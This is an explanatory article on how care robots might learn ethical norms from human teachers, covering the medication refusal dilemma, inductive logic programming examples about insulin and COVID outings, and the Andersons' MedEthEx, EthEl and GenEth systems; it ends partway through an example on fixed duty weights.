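# Ethical Decision-Making in Care Robots: Learning Norms of Conduct from Human Teachers

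## What ethical choices does a care robot face?

A care robot helps people who are old, ill or disabled, or those who look after them. Demand for care robots comes from ageing populations and a care workforce that is not growing fast enough. Stegner and Mutlu (2022), in *Designing for Caregiving*, put the expected US shortage at 355,000 caregivers by 2040. The robots' tasks range from lifting somebody out of bed to suggesting a glass of water, and nearly all take place close to a person who depends on help, often in that person's bedroom or bathroom.

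A care robot faces ethical choices, most of them small. For example, a woman on a low-salt diet may ask for crisps, or a man with dementia may want to go out alone at dusk. Engineers can write instructions for some situations in advance, but probably not for all, so some researchers have proposed that a robot learn its norms from cases that a human has judged right or wrong. A norm here is a rule about what a situation requires, allows or forbids. Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, call the human judge the robot's "ethical teacher", who may be one person or a group.

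### What care robots do in 2026

Care robots help people physically, monitor and remind them, or keep them company, and one machine may do several of these. *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care* (2026), a case study from the International Federation of Robotics, uses "care robot" only for machines that help physically and calls the talking ones social robots. A wider definition that includes both suits ethics better, because a robot that only talks can still pester people, mislead them or report on them.

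Care workers most want physical help, which is also where robots are furthest behind. Researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea surveyed 115 nursing home workers in August and September 2026 and found that they most wanted help moving people, for example from a bed to a wheelchair, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026). Miller, Almheiri and colleagues' *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that lifted a medical mannequin from a hospital bed, carried it to a wheelchair and set it down without anyone intervening. The mannequin weighed 15 kg, and the robot's joints limit it to about 35 kg, less than almost any adult weighs. The robot was also replaying movements worked out beforehand in simulation, so it could not have adjusted its grip if a real person had flinched.

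Simpler machines have reached a few homes. Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with one telescoping gripper, went on sale in May 2026 for nearly $30,000. O'Brien (2026) reports in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* that it can fetch a water bottle and hold it while a person drinks through a straw. O'Brien adds that humanoids are still far from useful in most homes, and that a falling one could injure a person who cannot get out of the way.

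Care robots are further along at reminding people to do things. In a University of New Hampshire pilot, a Stretch 4 works in an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire, where several times a day it prompts Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old with a brain injury and dementia, to exercise, eat, drink or take his medicine. Brenda Marquis, who looks after her husband and uses a wheelchair, told O'Brien that she can now leave him with the robot and go shopping. ElliQ, a tabletop device with a screen, has been on sale since 2022. It starts conversations unprompted and reminds users about medication. Some older people in New York get one free through the state's Office for the Aging, as Fortune (2026) reports.

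Older people themselves seem to want monitoring more than anything else. The Kyung Hee researchers also surveyed 104 people aged 65 and over who live in the community, and the most popular item, chosen by 32.7%, was a safety check during bathing and toilet use, where a sensor is probably most intrusive.

Companion robots are the most established kind of robot in care homes, at least in Germany. Navel, a 72 cm robot with large eyes, addresses residents by name and brings up things they told it before. Its manufacturer counted 100 in daily use in residential care by March 2026, according to heise online's *Soon 100 social robots from Navel Robotics in use*. Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026) describes robots that both chat and give medication reminders as a fixed part of the routine in some German facilities. None of these robots is left in charge. In the two homes where Evangelische Heimstiftung,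 a large non-profit care provider, has tested Navel since late 2023, a member of staff starts each session and stays for it. IFR reports that the provider found no measurable cut in workload and that staff often had more to do.

Each of these jobs raises awkward questions. A robot washing somebody who pulls away has to decide whether to continue, and 31.7% of the older people in the Korean survey worried about robots touching their bodies. With a bathroom monitor, somebody has to decide who can see the recordings. Residents may also become attached to a robot, as one in the German pilot did to Navel ("I have grown attached to him"), which raises the question of what happens when the pilot ends. The standard test dilemma in this field comes from a job that seems less harmful, reminding somebody to take a tablet.

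### The medication refusal case

A robot reminds a person to take medicine at the prescribed time, and the person does not take it. What should the robot do next? It has four main options:

- accept the refusal and record it
- remind the person again later
- try to persuade, for instance by explaining what the medicine is for
- notify a carer, who may be a nurse, a relative or a doctor

Researchers call the last of these escalation: passing a decision or a report to a responsible human.

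Each way a robot can respond to a refusal has a drawback. Accepting it avoids conflict but may harm the person's health. Reminding the person again is polite, but it becomes nagging by the sixth reminder. Persuasion appeals to the person's own reasons, but it can turn into pressure, perhaps more easily when the person has grown fond of the robot. The robot's manner also matters. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), an interview study, one participant wanted the robot to know "if the person likes being told or asked".

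Notifying a carer discloses something private and takes time from people who have little, though it looks safe and designers may be tempted to make it the default. Ten participants in *Stakeholder Insights* wanted a carer brought in when a robot detects certain kinds of disorientation. Seven also thought that a carer's tolerance for the system strongly affects whether a household keeps using it. In care homes, an alert can also delay care for other residents. Stegner and Mutlu followed caregivers through their shifts in an assisted living facility with at least one caregiver for every ten residents, a slightly better ratio than usual. They saw caregivers interrupt a task to answer another call while the first resident waited. A needless alert from a robot would add to those interruptions.

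The best option depends on what the medicine is, how bad it is to miss one dose, whether the person refused, forgot or didn't hear, and, if she refused, whether she understands what she is refusing. The case as described leaves these facts out. Two simple rules would let a designer ignore them, but both lead to mistakes.

The rule "obey the user" can fail when the user is mistaken. For example, a man with dementia who needs a daily tablet to prevent seizures might tell the robot that he has already taken it, when the pill dispenser shows that he has not. A robot that obeys will record a refusal and leave, and he may have a seizure because of his mistake. The rule also doesn't specify who the user is. All but one of the caregivers whom Stegner and Mutlu interviewed about giving a robot commands thought that it should follow a hierarchy of authority, and one suggested that a nurse manager set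 its priorities. Another caregiver remembered a resident saying that she wanted somebody to kill her, which no one would want a robot to treat as an instruction.

The rule "protect health" also works badly. Suppose a clear-headed woman of 85 has stopped taking her cholesterol tablet because it makes her legs ache, and has told her doctor so. A robot bound to protect her health has a reason to remind her, argue with her and report her every day until she gives in. Or suppose she feels faint and wants to speak to a nurse before she takes her blood pressure tablet. The tablet could lower her pressure further and make her fall. A robot that urges her to take it could harm the health it is meant to protect, because it usually knows only the prescription schedule, which can be wrong on a given day.

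The natural repair is to add exceptions: obey unless the danger is serious, or protect health unless the person understands the risk. These are better rules. They also bring back the questions that the simple versions were meant to avoid, since somebody still has to say how serious is serious and how much understanding is enough. (Whether anyone may override a refusal that the person fully understands is a separate and older dispute.)

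### Why the principles of medical ethics do not settle it

Medicine already has terms for such conflicts in the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Designers of ethical care robots have borrowed these principles. Autonomy means respecting people's choices, beneficence means doing good, non-maleficence means avoiding harm, and justice means treating people fairly. Few people would reject any of them, but Dyoub and colleagues give two reasons why a programmer cannot simply program them into a robot.

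The terms "harm" and "choice" are open to interpretation. People could disagree about whether one missed vitamin tablet is a harm, or whether a quarrel about it is. When the man with dementia declines his seizure tablet because he thinks he has taken it, he may not be making a choice about his treatment. Clinicians would ask whether he has decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. He could have capacity at breakfast but not by evening, and he could be able to decide what to eat but not which drugs to stop.

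The principles also conflict. If a woman who understands the risk declines an important heart drug, autonomy favours accepting her decision and beneficence favours trying to change it. Non-maleficence supports both choices, since missing the dose may harm her and so may prolonged pressure to take it. Justice also matters if the robot calls a nurse away from someone else. Beauchamp and Childress give no fixed ranking of the principles. They expect people to weigh them in each case, which a robot cannot do unless someone gives it a method.

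A designer could fill the gap with more specific rules, such as "if missing the dose could cause serious harm within a day, try once to persuade, then notify the nurse". Dyoub and colleagues hold that experts cannot write enough of these rules to cover every situation. They give little support for this claim, and it may be too pessimistic for a narrow task. The robot in New Hampshire runs on a programmed care protocol short enough for the couple to keep on their wall, and it seems to serve them well. The argument is stronger for a robot that does many jobs for many people, because it faces many more combinations of circumstances and new ones keep arising.

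### Learning from judged cases

The alternative is supervised learning, in which a program learns a general rule from examples that come with the right answers. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. For a care robot, each example is a labelled case, which describes a situation and an action and gives the teacher's verdict.

Suppose the teacher supplies two examples. In the first, a woman who knows what her vitamin tablet is for declines it, the robot accepts and records her refusal, and the teacher's verdict is "right". In the second, the man with dementia declines his seizure tablet because he mistakenly believes he has already taken it, the robot again accepts and records the refusal, and the verdict is "wrong". A learning program looks for a difference between the situations that explains the different verdicts, but at least two rules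 fit both examples. Accepting a refusal may be wrong when the missed dose is dangerous, or when the person is mistaken about the facts.

A third case, in which the woman understands the risk and still declines her heart drug, would distinguish between the two rules. If the teacher judges it right to accept her answer, the robot can reject the rule about danger and keep the rule about mistakes. If the teacher judges it wrong, the reverse happens. So what the robot learns depends on which cases it gets as well as on the verdicts, and the informative cases tend to be those decent people disagree about. Such cases are also hard to find, and Dyoub and colleagues name the scarcity of training examples as a major challenge for ethical learning in general.

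In a 2008 paper on machine morality, Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit called writing the rules in advance the top-down approach and learning them from examples the bottom-up approach. A nurse or an inspector can read top-down rules before the robot meets a patient, but the rules can fail in situations that nobody foresaw. A bottom-up robot may cope with unforeseen situations if they resemble the ones it has learned from, but it will reproduce its teacher's mistakes, and depending on the method it may be hard to find out what rule it has learned. Hybrid approaches combine the two. A designer might fix a few limits by hand, such as never offering more than the prescribed dose, and let the robot learn from cases when to remind, when to persuade and when to call someone. Dyoub and colleagues favour a combination. So far there is little evidence from working robots about when to call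 someone. Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026), in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, reviewed the newest generation of care robots, which use large language models mainly for conversation, and found that few studies report how often a robot escalated a problem to a person or what should make a carer step in.

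## How can a robot learn a rule from a teacher's verdicts?

Dyoub and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an imaginary care home, where a robot, Hal, runs errands for the residents and a human, Robin, is its ethical teacher. Many of the residents are diabetic. Carla tells Hal that another resident, Dave, has some insulin, and asks Hal to take it for her. Hal has never had such a request, so it asks Robin whether this would be all right. Robin asks whether Hal knows if Dave is diabetic, since a diabetic who loses his insulin could come to serious harm. From this case and a few like it, Hal learns a rule that it can apply to later requests.

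The learning in this story is an actual computation, small enough to follow by hand, but the story involves no physical robot or real residents.

### Rules that cope with missing information

Hal stores its knowledge as facts and rules in answer set programming, a way of writing logic for computers. A programmer writes down what is true and what follows from what, and a program called a solver works out which sets of conclusions fit all of it. Each such set is an answer set, and a program may have one, several or none. A typical rule looks like this:

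```
H ← A, B, not C
```

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". So H holds if A and B hold and the solver cannot derive C.

The "not" in such a rule is weaker than the "not" of ordinary speech. "Not C" holds whenever the solver fails to derive C, either because C is false or because nobody has entered anything about it. Logicians call this negation as failure. People reason this way when they see no 3.15 train in a railway timetable and conclude that there isn't one.

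Negation as failure suits ethics because most ethical rules have exceptions. *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents* (Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues, 2020) uses it to judge the answers of a sales chatbot. Under one of its rules, an answer that makes a health claim is unethical if the claim has no verified certificate. If the chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight and no certificate is on file, the solver concludes that the answer is unethical. If someone then adds a certificate, the solver withdraws the conclusion. In classical logic, a new fact can never remove an old conclusion, so a programmer would have to prove that no exception applied before concluding anything.

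### From six verdicts to one rule

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a kind of machine learning that produces rules of this sort from examples. It starts from background knowledge B, a set of positive examples E⁺ and a set of negative examples E⁻, and it searches for a hypothesis H, which is a set of rules, such that

```
B ∪ H ⊨ e   for every e in E⁺
B ∪ H ⊭ e   for every e in E⁻
```

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". The background and the new rules together must entail every positive example and none of the negative ones. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) gives the usual names for these conditions, completeness and consistency. For Hal, a positive example is a case that Robin has judged unethical, because "unethical" is the conclusion that Hal is learning to draw. (GenEth, an older ethics system that also uses ILP, learns from scores for duties instead of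 from plain facts.)

Taken strictly, the two conditions do not allow for any mistakes by the teacher. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) states the goal more loosely, as covering as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

Dyoub and colleagues gave the learning program six labelled cases about insulin. Everyone in them has some.

| Person and time | Does Hal have a record that the person is not diabetic? | Verdict on taking the insulin |
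|---|---|---|
| p1, time 1 | No | Unethical |
| p1, time 5 | Yes | Not unethical |
| p2, time 2 | Yes | Not unethical |
| p2, time 7 | No | Unethical |
| p4, time 3 | Yes | Not unethical |
| p5, time 4 | No | Unethical |

They also supplied mode declarations, which are templates for what a rule may contain. The conclusion had to take the form "taking insulin from this person at this time is unethical". The conditions could use only one fact, `notdiabetic`, which the rule could require to be present or absent.

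The program, XHAIL, works in three steps.

**Abduction** means reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. XHAIL lists the conclusions that the missing rule has to produce. The three conclusions here are that it is unethical to take insulin from p1 at time 1, from p2 at time 7 and from p5 at time 4.

In the **deduction** step, XHAIL finds the conditions for each of the three conclusions by collecting everything that the templates permit and that was true in that case. For p1, it finds that p1 is a person, that 1 is a time, and that there is no record of p1 being non-diabetic. The other two cases yield the same conditions. XHAIL then replaces the particular people and times with variables, which leaves three identical rules.

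**Induction** is a process of pruning. As Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, explain, XHAIL deletes as many rules and conditions as it can while still getting every example right. The three copies shrink to one. The condition about diabetes has to stay, because without it the rule would also forbid the three cases that Robin found acceptable. The result is

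```
unethical(takeInsulinFrom, V1, V2) ←
    person(V1), time(V2), not notdiabetic(V1, V2)
```

In this double negative, `notdiabetic` is a fact that somebody has to enter, and the "not" in front of it means that nobody has. So it is unethical for Hal to take a person's insulin unless it knows that the person is not diabetic. Hal must leave Dave's insulin alone if Dave is diabetic, or if it doesn't know whether he is. That fits Robin's worry, and it seems a sensible default when a mistake could put somebody in hospital.

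The search was very easy, however, because Dyoub and colleagues had already decided that diabetes was the fact that mattered. With only one fact, four rules were possible: taking insulin is always unethical, never unethical, unethical when there is a record of the person being non-diabetic, or unethical when there is no such record. The two verdicts about p1 are enough to rule out all but the last.

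### The COVID case

In the other example, Dave asks Hal to go with him to the bar for a coffee during the pandemic. Hal consults Robin again, and Robin asks whether Dave has tested positive.

XHAIL again gets six labelled situations. In two, somebody with a positive test goes out, and the verdict is "unethical". In three, somebody with no positive test on record goes out, which is acceptable. In the last, p2 has tested positive but stays in, which is also acceptable. That case keeps XHAIL from learning that a positive test is unethical in itself. It learns instead that going out while positive is unethical.

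A resident who hasn't been tested may go to the bar, but a resident whose diabetes status hasn't been checked keeps his insulin. Both defaults come from the teacher, who accepted outings for untested people and rejected taking insulin from people with no record. A teacher can settle what a robot should do when it doesn't know something by judging cases in which that information is missing. This is a strength of the method, but a teacher who isn't thinking about gaps in the records could set a default by accident.

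Later another resident, Sara, asks Hal to help her go down to the gym. Hal tested her two days earlier, and she was positive but had no symptoms. Hal refuses and explains why.

This refusal is easier to defend than most that a care robot might make, because it protects the other residents rather than Sara herself. Respect for her autonomy doesn't normally extend to letting her infect them. But the rule would also forbid Hal from helping her leave during a fire or go to a hospital appointment, because none of the labelled cases included a good reason for going out. If Sara can't walk without help, refusing to accompany her comes close to confining her to her room.

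The refusal may also not follow from the rule. The rule applies only if the person is positive at the time of going out, and Sara's result is two days old. In the labelled cases, p1 is positive at time 2 and goes out at time 3, and the verdict on that outing is "not unethical". If each time step is a day, Hal should let Sara go. The refusal would follow if the steps were longer, or if another rule treated a positive result as current for about a week. Dyoub and colleagues don't say how long a step is, and their background knowledge contains no such rule.

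### What the insulin rule leaves out

Suppose Hal has a record that Dave is not diabetic, and Dave says that he wants to keep his insulin. The learned rule doesn't forbid taking it, whether Carla is about to fall into a coma or only wants a spare.

Both gaps come from the cases and templates, not from XHAIL. In the six cases, nobody agreed or objected, and Carla's need for the insulin never varied. A learning program cannot discover that a feature matters if the feature never appears in its cases. Even with better cases, the templates would have ruled out a rule that covered consent or Carla's need. They had no term for consent, and the conclusion could mention only the person who holds the insulin, so no rule could refer to Carla.

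Whether Hal would take the insulin depends on what it does when no rule forbids an action. Dyoub and colleagues gave their 2020 chatbot a rule that treats any answer as ethical unless the solver can show it is unethical. With the same rule, Hal would class taking insulin from an unwilling Dave as ethical.

Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, describe a safer arrangement for a program that checks customer service chats. If the solver reaches no verdict either way, a human supervisor labels the case and the program learns a rule from it. If Hal worked this way, it would ask Robin about Dave's objection, but it would also have to ask about every other non-diabetic, because the insulin rule yields no verdict for them either. In the care robot paper, Hal consults Robin about "new" cases, but Dyoub and colleagues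 don't explain how it would recognise a new case.

One more labelled case would expose the problem, because the current rule gets it wrong. In this case, p6 has insulin and is on record as non-diabetic but refuses to hand the insulin over, and Robin's verdict is "unethical".

Adding the case to the list would not be enough to correct the rule. With the existing vocabulary p6 looks exactly like the three people whose insulin Hal was allowed to take. The descriptions match and the verdicts differ, so no rule can satisfy both conditions of ILP, and the search fails. The failure is useful, because it tells the designer that some relevant fact is missing from the descriptions. The designer then has to choose a word for it, and the choice affects what Hal does:

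- **"Refuses".** XHAIL could keep the old rule and add another, that taking insulin from someone who refuses is unethical. But a man who is asleep hasn't refused, and Hal could take his insulin while he slept.
- **"Consents".** Now a missing record counts as a lack of consent, which is more cautious. Robin would have to go back and confirm that the three people in the acceptable cases had agreed, or the contradiction would remain.

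The condition about consent creates another difficulty. If everyone in the acceptable cases consented and nobody in the unethical ones did, then "unethical without consent" explains all seven verdicts by itself. XHAIL selects the shortest rule that fits, so it would drop the condition about diabetes. To restore that condition, Robin would need to judge as unethical a case in which a diabetic agrees to give insulin away.

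The 2020 chatbot paper shows the same kind of correction in practice. Its learning program received five labelled answers, one at a time. The first was an uncertified claim that a product was a healthy way to remove hair, and from it the program learned the rule that every answer is unethical. The third answer was acceptable and had a certificate, so the program narrowed the rule to answers without one. If training had stopped after four answers, this rule would have fitted all of them but wrongly forbidden most of what a chatbot says, such as its opening hours. The fifth answer was acceptable and had neither a health claim nor a certificate, so the program added the condition that an unethical answer must make such a claim.

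### The dilemma behind the example

Dyoub and colleagues adapted the insulin story from a harder problem that Trevor Bench-Capon had used. *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, analyses a version in which Hal is a human with diabetes. He has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some. Carla, who is also diabetic, has insulin in her house, which Hal has no permission to enter. The problem is whether he may break in and take it and, if he does, whether he must pay her back.

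Atkinson and Bench-Capon track whether each person has insulin, has money and is alive. They list the arguments for and against each action and the value each argument serves, which is either life or freedom. Freedom depends on having money. When two arguments conflict, the one that serves the more important value takes priority. If life outranks freedom and both people count equally, Hal should take the insulin in three of the four possible starting situations. The exception is when neither has money, because then nobody can replace Carla's supply and she may die. He has to compensate her only if he has money and she doesn't.

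The robot's learned rule would give the opposite answer in those three situations. Carla is diabetic in all of them, so the rule always forbids taking her insulin. This may not matter much in a care home, but the simple rule works there because the adaptation removed the emergency. A nurse can presumably get more insulin, and nobody has to break into a house.

The original case also treats ignorance differently. The human Hal cannot know whether Carla has money. If he has none himself, he may be taking insulin that she can't replace. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call it "morally excusable" for him to take it anyway, but not morally correct if she turns out to be unable to replace it. Under the robot's rule, ignorance is decisive, regardless of what happens to the person who goes without.

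A programmer who writes the rules by hand is likely to think of more of these facts. SWI-Prolog's *use insulin*, a hand-written program based on Bench-Capon's example, has separate entries for who needs insulin and who has paid for it.

The comparison also shows that the robot does not learn the teacher's reason. Robin's reason was that taking the insulin might harm Dave, but XHAIL received only the verdict. The same reason would apply to taking Dave's inhaler or his walking frame. Because the learned rule covers only insulin, Hal would need a new set of labelled cases for each of these.

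### Why use ILP?

Most machine learning is statistical. A neural network, for example, adjusts very many numerical weights until its outputs match the training examples. Dyoub and colleagues chose ILP instead because it can learn from few examples and produces results people can read.

Readability is the stronger argument. Anyone who knows the notation can see within a minute that the insulin rule doesn't mention consent. A neural network trained on the same six cases would have the same gap, but nobody could find it by looking at the weights. People can also correct a rule by hand, and the robot can give the rule's conditions as its explanation. In the 2020 chatbot work, the user sees that an answer is unethical because it makes a health claim without a verified certificate. Such an explanation can be accurate even when the rule is wrong, so Hal could correctly tell an unwilling Dave why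 its rule allowed it to take his insulin.

Cropper and Dumančić confirm that ILP can learn from very few examples, often from one. But they also note that the number of possible rules is infinite unless somebody restricts it, and that choosing a suitable restriction is a major challenge. Hal needed only a handful of cases because its designers had left it four rules to choose from. If it had twenty facts about each resident, it would have far more rules to tell apart, and Robin would have to judge more cases.

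Dyoub and colleagues haven't shown how well the method works on cases that the program has not seen. Their care robot paper contains only the two illustrations. In 2021 they had tried their chat monitor on what they call "a very small set of examples". They wrote that there are no objective, measurable criteria for evaluating moral machines. That may be true of whether a machine is right, but someone could still count how often Hal's rules agree with Robin's verdicts on fifty new cases.

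Such a test would need cases, and the group found few for either the chat monitor or the care robot. They explain that machine ethics is a young field and that privacy makes real incidents hard to obtain. In 2021 they launched a web application to collect examples of unethical behaviour in customer service. A year later, they still listed collecting a large number of scenarios for the care robot as future work. Law has more cases because courts record their decisions, and *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a tool that uses ILP to learn from these decisions.

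More cases would bring a problem of their own, at least for XHAIL. In 2019 Dyoub and colleagues timed it on an ordinary laptop. The induction step took 0.055 seconds when there was one rule to learn and 8.8 seconds when there were three, about 160 times as long. XHAIL also has to start again from the whole set of examples whenever a new one arrives, which is awkward for a robot that should learn from each new request. The group planned to switch to ILED, a program that revises its existing rules, and used it for the chatbots in 2020 and 2021. For the care robot they went back to XHAIL, which is fine for six cases but probably not for a few years of them. (For risks that come in degrees, Dyoub and Lisi, in *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules*, later used fuzzy logic.)

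### Can language models supply the missing features?

Since 2025, several research groups have combined ILP with large language models, partly to make ILP less dependent on a vocabulary that experts choose. This work is directly relevant to Hal's difficulty with consent.

The combinations differ in what they leave to the expert. In *ALBI* (2026), a language model proposes rules and a logic program tests them against the examples, but the expert still lists the facts that a rule may use. In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025), the language model draws up that list too. The neural network in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* can produce readable rules in a new domain without retraining. However, it needs a yes or no for every feature of every case, so it doesn't suit a robot whose records have gaps.

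*ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the vocabulary matters. The study tested whether a standard ILP program could learn nine kinds of poker hand from the suit and rank of each card. The task was disguised as a puzzle about trains so that a language model couldn't rely on knowing poker. When the cards had no fixed positions, the ILP program learned none of the nine on its own. It succeeded in 58% of trials when language models invented intermediate concepts, such as two cards having the same colour, and in 80% when a logic program also checked each concept against examples.

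That is a large gain, but every invented concept was a combination of facts already in the data, and no combination of `hasInsulin` and `notdiabetic` can express an objection from Dave. Yu and colleagues deliberately kept general knowledge out of their experiment. A language model that used it might well suggest consent as a concept, but somebody would still have to make sure Hal asks Dave and records his answer.

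Language models could also help choose the cases that Robin judges. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples. To narrow them down, the algorithm in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) has a language model propose candidate programs and gives each a probability. It then picks the input whose correct output would be most informative, asks for that output, and discards the candidates that give a different one. It stops when one group of candidates that behave alike has more than half the probability. On a benchmark of programs to reconstruct from examples, the algorithm raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model alone and needed up to 10.5 fewer examples.

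The idea is attractive for Hal because examples are scarce, and Robin would spend time on the few cases that matter. Suppose one candidate rule allows taking insulin from any known non-diabetic and another allows it only with consent. The rules give different verdicts when a non-diabetic objects, so Hal would ask Robin about that case before anyone made the request. But Chan and Cotterell assume that each question has one fixed right answer and that whoever answers always gives it. A human teacher may judge the same case differently on a different day, and one wrong verdict would eliminate the correct rule.

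## How can a robot learn to weigh conflicting duties?

Hal's rules classify each action separately as unethical or not. This is little help in the medication refusal case, where several responses may be defensible and each serves one duty but partly compromises another. A robot there has to compare its options and choose the best.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, have built a series of programs that learn to make such comparisons. The programs use ILP, as Hal does, but their labelled cases have a different form. Each case compares two actions, gives a number for how well each action satisfies each duty, and records which action the ethical teacher prefers.

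The approach starts from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. Each duty is binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross gave no method for deciding which duty is stronger and relied on intuition. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that people could then justify whatever they felt like doing by insisting that the duty supporting it mattered most. They propose collecting cases on which ethicists agree and using a program to look for the principle behind the verdicts.

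They had already programmed the version of utilitarianism whose only duty is to produce the most net pleasure. Their program, JEREMY, multiplied each person's estimated pleasure by its likelihood and added up the results. The arithmetic was easy, but most ethicists think the theory conflicts with firm intuitions, such as that it is wrong to kill one person to save several.

### MedEthEx

MedEthEx, the program described in the 2006 paper, advises health workers on one kind of dilemma. When a competent adult rejects a treatment that a health worker recommended, the worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final.

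The program considers non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and leaves out justice. Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for maximal satisfaction. For non-maleficence, −2 means the action will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores 2 if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and 1 if not. A fully autonomous decision is based on enough understanding and is not distorted by outside constraints, such as a lack of money, or by inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

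These scores allow 18 cases. Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four of them, taking the verdicts from a book on medical decisions and from Susan Anderson's own judgement. The scores below are in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept |
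| A medicine that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is depressed | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again |

MedEthEx learned that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal. This principle is sensible, and a nurse could apply it without a computer.

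Anderson and colleagues call the result philosophically interesting because it supports Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, but the support is thin. No training case involved harm without a loss of benefit, and the cancer patient stood to suffer both. The program's rule treats harm alone as enough because the program puts conditions on as few duties as it can. Full autonomy settles nine of the 18 cases, but the principle leaves the health worker to make the hard judgment of whether a refusal is fully autonomous.

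### From advice to reminders

The Andersons' next system, EthEl (short for "ethical eldercare robot"), reminds patients to take medicine and must decide when to stop reminding and notify an overseer, usually a doctor. The Andersons put its principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot, and described the result in *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010). The robot could walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk, and email the overseer. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

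The overseer enters five things about each medicine:

- when the patient should take it
- the most harm that missing it could do
- how many hours that harm would take to develop
- the most good it could do
- how many hours it would take for that good to be lost

Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that the robot uses these entries to calculate how the duty scores change over time. Missing a dose hardly matters in the first minutes, so respecting the patient's autonomy takes priority and the robot does not intervene. As the possible harm or lost benefit grows, reminding the patient becomes preferable to waiting. The robot notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

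The same paper imagines a fuller version at work in an assisted living facility. A resident who is busy talking tells the robot that he will take his medicine later. The medicine would only make him more comfortable, so the robot accepts the delay and continues its rounds. Later, a doctor indicates that the resident will soon be in much pain without it. The robot reminds him again and, when he ignores the reminder, fetches a nurse. A fixed rule such as "notify after two refusals" would not account for the change in how much he needs the medicine. The scenario illustrates how a robot could behave and was not tested in a trial.

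### How GenEth learns a principle

The designers of MedEthEx chose its duties and scales before training began. In GenEth, a later program, an ethicist builds them up while entering cases. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, define its parts as follows:

- A **feature** is something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm or respect for autonomy. An integer gives the degree to which it is present (positive) or absent (negative).
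- A **duty** is an obligation to maximise or minimise a feature. If an action involves 1 degree of harm, it scores −1 on the duty to minimise harm.
- An **action** is a list of its scores on all the duties.
- A **case** compares two actions by their duty differentials, which show how much better or worse one action satisfies each duty than the other does.

The medication refusal case gives a simple example. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, score notifying the overseer (1, −1), where the numbers stand for preventing harm and respecting autonomy. Not notifying scores (−1, 1). If the ethicist prefers notifying, the program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one:

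```
(1, −1) − (−1, 1) = (2, −2)
```

This is a positive case, in which notifying is 2 degrees better at preventing harm and 2 degrees worse for autonomy. Subtracting the other way round gives the negative case (−2, 2), which the principle must exclude, so the program gets two examples from one verdict by the ethicist.

A principle consists of alternative sets of lower bounds on the differentials:

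```
a1 is preferable to a2 if
    (Δd1 ≥ v1 and Δd2 ≥ v2 and ...)
 or (Δd1 ≥ u1 and Δd2 ≥ u2 and ...)
 or ...
```

Here Δd1 is the differential for one duty, Δd2 is the differential for another, and v1, u1 and so on are the bounds the program has to find. Each line in brackets is a clause, and the formula is true if at least one clause is true.

GenEth begins with a single clause whose bounds are all at their minimum, so it accepts every case, including the negative ones. The program then raises the bounds until the clause accepts no negative cases. If this also excludes a positive case, the program adds another clause with minimum bounds and raises them until the new clause accepts the excluded case and no negative ones. It repeats this until the principle accepts every positive case and no negative ones.

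### Why fixed weights can fail

A simpler way to balance duties than using lower bounds would be to give each duty a fixed weight, multiply each score by its duty's weight, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total. The following invented example, with two duties, benefit and autonomy, shows how that can go wrong.

Suppose a robot can either remind a woman once more about her calcium tablet or leave her alone. Reminding her is 1 degree better for benefit and 2 degrees worse for autonomy, and the teacher prefers it, so the differentials are (1, −2). In a second case, the robot can either follow a man from room to room until he takes a more useful tablet or leave him alone. Following him would bring twice the benefit and twice the intrusion of the reminder, and the teacher prefers that the robot leave him alone, so the differentials are (−2, 4).

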